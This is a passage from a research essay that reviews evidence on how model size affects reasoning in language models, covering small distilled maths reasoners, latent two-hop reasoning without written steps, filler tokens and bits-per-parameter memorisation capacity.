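| DASD-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 88.5 | 83.3 | – | Yan and colleagues |
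| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | – | 92.5 | 93.2 | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | – | 93.1 | 94.2 | Xu and colleagues |

SmolLM3 and VibeThinker-3B are the same size, but their AIME 2025 scores are 55 points apart. VibeThinker-3B scored within 2 points of DeepSeek V3.2, which has over 200 times as many parameters. The pattern extends below a billion parameters. Chandra's February 2026 blog post, *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, compares MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters and scored 15.5% on AIME, with SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion and scored 0.3%. Chandra notes that the comparison is unfair because only MobileLLM-R1 had been trained to reason, but that difference is why the comparison shows the effect of training.

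Limite 1B also weakens the idea that the 2022 threshold really depended on pretraining compute. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining its 1 billion parameters on 237 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a ninetieth of the compute Google used for the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, the smallest LaMDA that chain-of-thought prompting helped on maths problems. The estimate leaves out later training and the compute used by any teacher model, so the total is higher.

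These models need to write a lot of text to reach their answers. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three years of AIME and one other contest. The models averaged 53.5% with reasoning mode on, writing about 18,000 tokens per answer, and 15.8% with it off, writing about 5,500.

Some of the high scores need qualifying. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Xu and colleagues took their competitors' results from published reports and leaderboards, so the models were not all tested under the same conditions. Raschka also advises keeping the 94.3% separate from a 97.1% that VibeThinker-3B reached by writing 32 solutions to each problem and checking their main claims. The ability is also narrow. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82.4%.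 Prignano and colleagues intend Limite 1B as a maths solver, not a general assistant.

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the science gap exists because reasoning can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge takes many. This fits the comparison with DeepSeek V3.2, but size alone can't explain the GPQA-Diamond results either, since Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2%.

A model's training data may also have included the test problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four recent base models, none of them in the table. One, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test problems and their answers word for word, although none of the four reproduced any of MATH-500. The AIME 2026 problems were public for months before Limite 1B appeared. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with their benchmarks, which catches copies but can miss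 paraphrases. Their better evidence is a test on programming contests held in the two months before VibeThinker-3B's release, where memorised AIME answers would not have helped. In that test, 123 of the model's 128 programs passed at the first attempt.

Even allowing for a lot of contamination, models with a few billion parameters can learn to reason in writing, at least in maths and programming.

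### What the teacher contributes

Large models still helped train these small ones. DASD-4B-Thinking learned from a teacher 30 times its size, and Xu and colleagues used unnamed "strong teacher models". Chandra notes that a teacher cannot pass on what it doesn't know. Students also usually perform worse than their teachers. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, a 235-billion-parameter teacher scored 92.1% on maths problems with open-ended answers, while its best student, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on maths questions, scored 81.3%.

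It is less clear how large the teacher has to be, because none of these studies varied only the teacher's size. Boizard and colleagues repeated their main experiments with a 49-billion-parameter teacher and students from Google's Gemma 3 family, and their key findings held. So a teacher with fewer than 100 billion parameters can be useful.

A stronger teacher apparently provides something besides correct answers, since a small model does not easily replace it even when given the solution. Li and colleagues had a frozen copy of each student act as its teacher, with access to the worked solution to every problem. In reasoning mode, the average score for the three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7%. Other settings brought modest gains, and some made the models collapse into repetition or corrupted text.

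### Twenty-nine traces

The clearest sign that size still matters comes from training on very little data. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version became substantially better at solving problems. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though their validation loss fell, which means they got better at predicting what a reasoning model would write in text outside the training set.

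One possible explanation is training capacity. A larger model has more parameters to adjust, so it might simply learn more from the same 29 examples. The researchers tested this with a rank-1 adapter. The weights in each part of a network form a matrix, a grid of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in it. A rank-1 adapter leaves the matrix W alone and adds the product of a single column a and a single row b:

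W′ = W + ab

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 LoRA adapter trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports detailed results for such an adapter on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 R1 traces. The adapter had under 10 million trainable parameters, less than 0.03% of the number in the model. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, it achieved 86% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

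A 1.5-billion-parameter model has over 150 times as many parameters as this adapter. If small models failed because they had too few parameters to adjust, the 32-billion-parameter model should also have failed when training adjusted only the adapter. Its advantage must come mainly from the parameters that this training did not change, which hold what it learned earlier.

Small models may need a larger change to their weights. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti used reinforcement learning to train models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics processor in less than a day. Adapters of rank 8, which add eight such products to each matrix, consistently failed. Adapters of rank 256 brought large gains in general-purpose models, but models already specialised in maths responded differently. The contrast with Ward and colleagues is only suggestive, because the training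 methods differed as well as the model sizes.

### Equal size and equal compute

The results are different with plenty of training data. Boizard and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on 1.3 million general questions. A teacher model answered each question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, so the two sets of training data differed only in whether the answers included reasoning traces. The table gives the student models' scores on maths problems with open-ended answers.

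| Student's parameters | Trained without traces (%) | Trained with traces (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 15.5 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 21.1 |

Reasoning traces helped at every size, and the gain at 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as large as at 14 billion. With a narrower training set of 300,000 maths questions, however, traces lowered the 0.5-billion model's score on the same problems by 5.3 points and raised the 1.5-billion model's by only 3.2. They also lowered scores on general open-ended questions, by 23.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.6 at 14 billion.

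*Scale or Reason?* is a source for the view that reasoning training is worthwhile only from about 7 billion parameters, but that figure concerns compute. Reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, and a developer could spend the same compute on training a larger model without them. On open-ended maths, the 7-billion model trained without traces did about as well as the 1.5-billion model trained with them, and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Boizard and colleagues conclude that traces are worth their compute only for open-ended tasks and only from 7 billion parameters. Even this is uncertain for training compute, because the paper contradicts itself. In one passage they write that, at every size they tested, models trained with traces fell short of models trained without them on the same compute. In another they write that models from 7 billion parameters upwards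 matched them.

Small models also use their written steps less efficiently. At 0.5 billion parameters, wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones, and at 14 billion they were about one and a half times as long. Since small models are wrong more often, they use more of their tokens on failed attempts.

Larger models still outperform smaller ones when both have been trained to reason. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) tested such models on maths, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8% and Qwen3-8B 59.4%, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 66.9% and gpt-oss-20b 59.5%. Lin and Huang then had a language model compare traces from questions that the larger model solved far more often. According to this comparison, larger models made more use of a problem's constraints to rule out wrong paths, while smaller ones relied on trial and error. This may be right,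 but Lin and Huang told the language model which trace was correct and asked why it succeeded, so their method could not reveal any strengths of the smaller models.

### Dormant ability or too little data?

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* suggests that large models already have much of the skill before they are trained on reasoning traces. On this reading, the 32-billion-parameter model learned the individual steps in pretraining, and 29 examples were enough to make it write them out at length and check them. The smaller models lacked this ability, so the same examples taught them only the style. The rank-1 result fits this reading, since a small adjustment seems more likely to bring out a skill than to create one.

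The rival explanation is that small models can learn from traces but need more of them, or more suitable ones. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, trained two small models on increasing numbers of competitive programming traces. Scores first fell, then rose faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. An experiment that stopped at 29 traces could have tested small models while their scores were still falling. The match between teacher and student may also matter. Yan and colleagues found that training worked better on passages that the teacher rated as probable and the student rated as improbable.

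The success of DASD-4B-Thinking does not decide between the two. Its 448,000 examples could have taught a 4-billion-parameter model something new, or brought out an ability that 29 examples could not reach. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary size independently of what a model can do before it sees any traces. Repeated attempts offer a way to measure that earlier ability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

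1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of its tries has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Researchers could continue pretraining a small model until it solved the same share of problems at least once in 100 tries as the 32-billion-parameter model, then fine-tune both on the same 29 traces. If dormant ability is what matters, they should improve by about the same amount. If the small model still lagged, but caught up when trained on thousands of traces or on traces from a better-matched teacher, the data explanation would be stronger. Graders would have to check the steps as well as the answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and a model with enough tries will sometimes guess right.

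The result would also matter for noisy training data, because a model that learns the skill from its training traces is more exposed to mistakes in them than one that has already learned the skill elsewhere and needs only a cue.

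## Reasoning without written steps

The small models that do well on AIME often write thousands of tokens before they answer. If telling a wrong training example from a right one takes reasoning at all, Premise 2 depends on latent reasoning, which happens without written steps. Models with 8 billion parameters can do a little latent reasoning, and the best frontier models can do more. It is hard to establish how much of this difference comes from size, because developers rarely change size alone.

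### How many steps fit into one pass

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a new hidden state from the hidden states that the layer below produced at the same position in the text and at earlier ones. Information only moves up the stack, so a step that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many such steps the model can carry out in sequence.

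Adding parameters raises this limit slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, and models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The larger models have about six times the parameters but only a third more layers. Their layers are also wider, which lets the network do more at once but doesn't add sequential steps.

Writing down intermediate results removes the limit, because each result enters the bottom layer as text and the whole stack is available for the next step. According to the theory summarized in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Tracking several cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps appears to fall outside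 this class, but a transformer can do it with a long enough chain of thought. The theory has little bearing on short problems, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) notes that it is unclear how much these bounds matter in practice for frontier models with more than a hundred layers.

A two-hop question needs only two steps in sequence, so any modern network has enough layers for it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is":

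1. At the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", the network retrieves the performer, and "John Lennon" becomes readable in the hidden state.
2. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, carries this result to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later layers at that position retrieve Lennon's spouse, and the model answers "Yoko Ono".

This can fail even when the model has both facts, because networks seem to store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose layer 20 supplies the performer of "Imagine" and layer 10 supplies Lennon's spouse. By the time the network has found Lennon, the hidden state has passed layer 10. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues tested this by copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. A chain of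 thought has the same effect, because the network processes the written name "John Lennon" from the first layer again.

But storage order can't be the whole problem. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, any two would be in the right order half the time. Models would then answer at least half of two-hop questions correctly, and more if they stored some facts in several places.

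### The first hop and the second

Model size affects the two hops differently. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

For the first hop, they converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into token probabilities, which the network normally does only after its last layer. This gave a score for how strongly the model was recalling Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the score was higher than for a prompt that named a different song or used a different relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

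For the second hop, they changed the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increased the recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model was using that name to find the mother, its output should have moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7 billion (%) | 13 billion (%) | 70 billion (%) |
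|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, different relation | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The first hop became more reliable with model size, but the second did not. The averages hide large differences between types of question. When the first hop was tested with a different song or other starting point, the number of question types with a success rate above 80% rose from 18 to 25 to 34 as the models grew. For the second hop, it fell from 10 to 7 to 5. Yet the second hop succeeded more than 80% of the time at every size on questions about the president of the country with a given anthem.

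These tests measure the direction of a change inside the network, not whether the answer is right. They also follow only one route through one layer, so they would understate larger models' progress if those models spread the second hop over more layers. But the test results agree with a 2023 behavioural study by Press and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite. It measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model fails a two-hop question although it can answer both parts separately. Larger models answered more single-hop and two-hop questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink. Larger models apparently know more facts but are no better at using one fact to find the next.

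### Facts that a model has only just learned

Correct answers about real people are hard to interpret because a model may have already seen the relevant facts combined. If it has read that Yoko Ono was married to the man who sang "Imagine", for example, it needs only one lookup. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They wrote 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them.

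For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without a chain of thought. The researchers included these answers to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. All four models could recall the separate facts. They answered the new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, loss was about as high on the correct answers as on answers shuffled between questions.

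The researchers then trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones, so that the facts were stored in the right order, but the model still failed. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person in its hidden state. The model learned to do this for the pairs in its training data but not for new ones.

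The same model could, however, combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes answer questions about Scala's creator or release year when the question mentioned only Nadia. Over 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If the two kinds of recall are independent, the model could recall both facts in about 64% of cases and combined them in a little under a third of those.

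The 20% result is the clearest evidence that a model with 8 billion parameters can reason latently, because no text on the web connects Nadia with Scala's creator. It also shows that two-hop reasoning does not always require 100 billion parameters. Balesni and colleagues do not establish how size affects this ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini failed on two invented facts, as the small models did, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and the researchers ran the successful version of the experiment only on Llama.

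They suspect that the failures occur because the intermediate name has two roles. When the network learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal representation that works for one role may not work for the other. They also considered whether networks represent facts learned in fine-tuning differently from those learned in pretraining, but point out that this would not explain why a model can combine one of each.

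### What the pretraining text has to contain

One possible explanation is that the network needs practice with the second fact. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus a friend and an enemy. The training text included every biography. For one group of people, it also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. People in the other group had friends and enemies only within that group and never appeared in a two-hop statement.

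After fine-tuning on questions about three-quarters of the first group, the best model with GPT-2's smallest architecture answered 76% of two-hop questions about the rest of that group. For the second group, accuracy was 1% to 2% under all nine ways of writing the extra statements. The researchers also compared three sizes on the second group, without the extra statements:

| Parameters | Single facts correct (%) | Two-hop questions correct (%) |
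|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93 | 1 |
| 354 million | 94 | 1 |
| 774 million | 94 | 1 |

The form of the practice mattered as much as its presence. Statements that named the intermediate person gave 2% accuracy when used alone. Statements that omitted the name gave 54% when written as ordinary sentences and 71% in a compact database format. Even in the first group, the models could not answer three-hop questions.

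Karmim and colleagues conclude that no number of parameters can replace a missing training signal, which goes further than their evidence from models of up to 774 million parameters. Their conclusion also has to fit with the Llama result, where Nadia had never appeared in a two-hop statement either. The two results are compatible if models need practice with the second fact rather than the first. Scala appears all over the web, often in sentences that refer to it indirectly, while the friends of people in Karmim and colleagues' second group had only their own biographies. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The 76% may not reflect general reasoning, since the researchers suspect that the extra statements taught the models associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

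Models seem to get this practice slowly from ordinary web text. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them on 1 trillion tokens of high-quality web text, and tested them on a task of seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years. Three more each match another person's birth year to that of one of the first three people. The last is a question about the birth year of one of these other people. All the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember any from training, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

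When the birth year was stated directly, every model retrieved it at least 99% of the time. With the extra hop, all but the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed within 5 points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the others, its accuracy is:

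accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 3

An accuracy of 50% gives s = 0.25, so even the best models were solving about one question in four.

This experiment is unusually informative about size because the transformers of different sizes learned from the same text. It suggests that, with 1 trillion tokens of this text, latent two-hop reasoning begins to appear between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion models also had nearly three times the compute of the 3-billion ones and six more layers, so parameter count may not be the direct cause. Each of the largest runs cost about $100,000. Allen-Zhu thinks bigger models may well learn the skill.

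Much smaller networks can also learn to reason without written steps when the training data are designed to teach it. Allen-Zhu cites earlier experiments with networks of under 100 million parameters, trained on artificial data full of multi-hop retrieval problems. A transformer with extra links between neighbouring tokens soon solved new problems of this kind almost perfectly. Although the task is narrow, the result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model's difficulty with seven sentences is not due to a shortage of parameters. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples from early in pretraining.

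### Doing the last steps silently

Size helped more clearly in an experiment on maths. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used three Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek R1. They let each model write a full chain of thought, cut it off at various points and made the model answer immediately. A model that can give the right answer before its text contains it must be doing the remaining work silently. Their score is:

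score = ∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

Here r is the share of the reasoning chain that remains visible to the model, a(r) is the model's accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. On English school maths, the score rose from 0.38 at 7 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. In Swahili, it rose from 0.08 to 0.30. On English AIME problems, it stayed between 0.03 and 0.06.

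This score reflects both latent reasoning and the ability to write good steps. A model that has written six good steps out of eight needs to complete only the last two without writing them down, and larger models write better steps. Liu and colleagues also found that the models had partly memorised the problems. With no written steps, the 32-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the school problems in English, French and Chinese.

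### Two and three hops in frontier models

Newer models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether they could immediately answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

Greenblatt designed the questions to make shortcuts difficult. The facts in each question are unrelated, so the combination is unlikely to appear in training text. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions so commonly used to introduce someone that resolving them hardly counts as a hop, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson.

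Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

One weakness of the Gemini result is that users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode. Greenblatt therefore wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would make the 60% figure too high. The unusual format might also have made the model perform worse.

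These scores depend on knowledge as well as reasoning, because a model must know who won an Oscar in a particular year before it can use the winner's birthday. When Greenblatt chose better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Much of Gemini's original lead may therefore come from remembering obscure prizewinners. In another test, Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem. Opus 4.5 then answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. That task requires only matching text between tables, but the contrast with 8-billion-parameter models that struggle with seven sentences is large.

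In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two questions as tests. The first was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The second was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly about 80% of the time in the best conditions, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

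### How long a task fits into one answer

Two-hop questions cover a small part of the reasoning a model might do without writing it down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in maths, programming, general knowledge and other areas. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning and measured each question's difficulty by how long a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pen and paper. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it has a 50% success rate.

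To find the horizon, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 20% of twelve-minute ones.

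GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days, which is equivalent to yearly growth of about 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold. Ward and colleagues obtained this interval by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with random selections of benchmarks, questions and model runs, and by allowing for errors in the human times. Those errors could be large, because people had timed only some of the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

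A second measure of difficulty, which did not rely on human times, was the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days. This interval is narrower partly because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the token counts.

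Some of the benchmarks test recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. It could also be too low, since reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately. Still, latent reasoning has clearly improved more slowly than written reasoning. An earlier study, which let models use chains of thought on software tasks, found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

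### Filler tokens

A model can also process extra tokens before its answer that contain no reasoning, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Each of these filler tokens goes through every layer of the network, so the model can compute and store more intermediate results to use in its answer. Filler tokens add no layers, so they can help with work that splits into parallel parts but can't increase the number of dependent steps the network can compute in sequence.

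Wei and colleagues found that filler dots did not help LaMDA 137B, and Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Pfau and colleagues then showed that a four-layer transformer with only 34 million parameters can learn to use filler. Its task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in each digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

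The network learned to solve the task perfectly with dots before the answer, but failed without them even after five times as many training steps. The dots allow a parallel solution. Each one can hold the sum of a different pair, the next layer can check whether a third item cancels that sum, and the answer's position can check whether any dot has a match.

To learn this, the network needed training data that also included written solutions listing the pair sums in a fixed order, which showed it how to divide up the work. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, did not teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from such dots.

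Some later models benefit without any such training. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports that counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the problem five times or adding 300 words of meaningless Latin worked equally well. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably from filler or repeats. Filler also contributed to the two-hop results above. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4 scored 17%.

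Brauer and colleagues found gains in two open models whose sizes are public. The table includes their results on simple systems of equations and Greenblatt's results on long arithmetic expressions.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not published | Arithmetic | 10.5 | 10.3 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | Arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | Greenblatt |
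| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | Arithmetic | 16.2 | 15.0 | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | Arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | Equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | Brauer and colleagues |

DeepSeek V3's score almost doubled on equations, but its small rise on arithmetic could be due to chance. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 4 points on a two-hop spelling task and nothing on addition. A large model may therefore not benefit, and whether it does can depend on the task.

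When Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, they could read the first number from the hidden states at early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing. Like LLaMA-2, DeepSeek V3 was better at retrieving facts than at combining them.

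To check that the model uses these hidden states, researchers copied the states at the filler dots from one problem into another. For systems of equations, this changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the problem the states came from. The dots were therefore part of the calculation, although most of the changed answers were wrong for both problems.

### Release dates and parameters

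The frontier results don't establish that latent reasoning grows with scale. The horizon study plots horizons against release dates, and although newer models have longer horizons, developers changed many things between 2019 and 2026. They used more and better training text, added synthetic problems and developed new kinds of reinforcement learning. Most stopped publishing the sizes of their best models, so the common assumption that newer models are larger is hard to check.

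A simple formula shows what this hides. Suppose that a model's horizon h depends on its number of parameters N and on the quality of its training Q:

log h = a + b log N + c log Q

If N and Q both grow over time, the yearly rise in log h is b times the yearly rise in log N, plus c times the yearly rise in log Q. The horizon study estimates only the total. If the horizon doubles every year, models could be doubling in size with the horizon growing in proportion, or size could make no difference and training could be improving. More data on release dates can't separate these explanations without the models' sizes.

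Newer models are not always better at latent reasoning. Opus 4.5 scores 45% on competition maths without written steps, compared with 37% for the older Opus 4, but it does worse on two-hop questions. Anthropic might have made Opus 4.5 smaller or trained it on a different mix of data, but outsiders can't tell. On Greenblatt's arithmetic test, GPT-4.1 scored 15.8%, the later GPT-5.1 scored 15.7%, and GPT-5.2 then reached 25.0%. Published model sizes don't predict the scores well either. DeepSeek V3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B but scored only half a point more.

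Comparing models from one family, trained in the same way, removes many of these differences, but the results are mixed. LLaMA-2 improved at the first hop but not the second from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The distilled Qwen models improved on school maths from 7 to 32 billion, and Allen-Zhu's transformers did better than guessing only at 8 billion. Karmim and colleagues' models did not improve at all below 1 billion. None of these experiments goes above 100 billion parameters, and the larger models usually had more compute as well.

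The Mistral models that Ariel and colleagues forced to answer immediately do include sizes above and below 100 billion parameters. The 675-billion-parameter model solved more than half of GSM8K's problems, while the 8.9-billion-parameter model can't have solved more than 30%, because written steps raised its score by 70 points. The larger model has a real advantage on school maths, but two models can't show whether scores rise gradually or suddenly with size, and either model may have memorised some of the answers. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on both sides of 100 billion parameters on the same text, then ask them to combine facts invented after training. A single run at 8 billion parameters costs about $100,000, so only a frontier developer could easily afford this test.

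## Whether small models have room for noise in pretraining

Premise 3 is that a small model has no spare parameters for storing wrong examples separately from right ones. This is easier to test than the premises about reasoning because researchers have measured how much a language model can store. A small model could fill up with random facts if it saw them often enough, but models store very little of what they see only once or twice. In pretraining, noise seems to do most of its harm by displacing useful text or slowing down learning, not by filling up the parameters.

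### Two bits per parameter

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so a fact with 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10 bits. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), an earlier paper in the series, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on the biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million invented people. Each biography gives random details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which come to 47.6 bits per person. Nothing in the data helps to predict these details, so a model can only get them right by storing them. Leaving out a similar term for the names, the calculation is:

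bits per parameter = N × (47.6 − ℓ) / P

Here N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters, and ℓ is the model's remaining loss on one person's details, in bits. A model that has stored nothing guesses at random and has ℓ = 47.6.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The balance between depth and width made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each didn't reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

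Capacity therefore grew in proportion to size, with no threshold. By this measure a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Later estimates of capacity differ by a factor of more than four. In *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimate about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies their method to tiny transformers trained on random labels and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both papers, capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the sizes of unpublished models from their factual knowledge.

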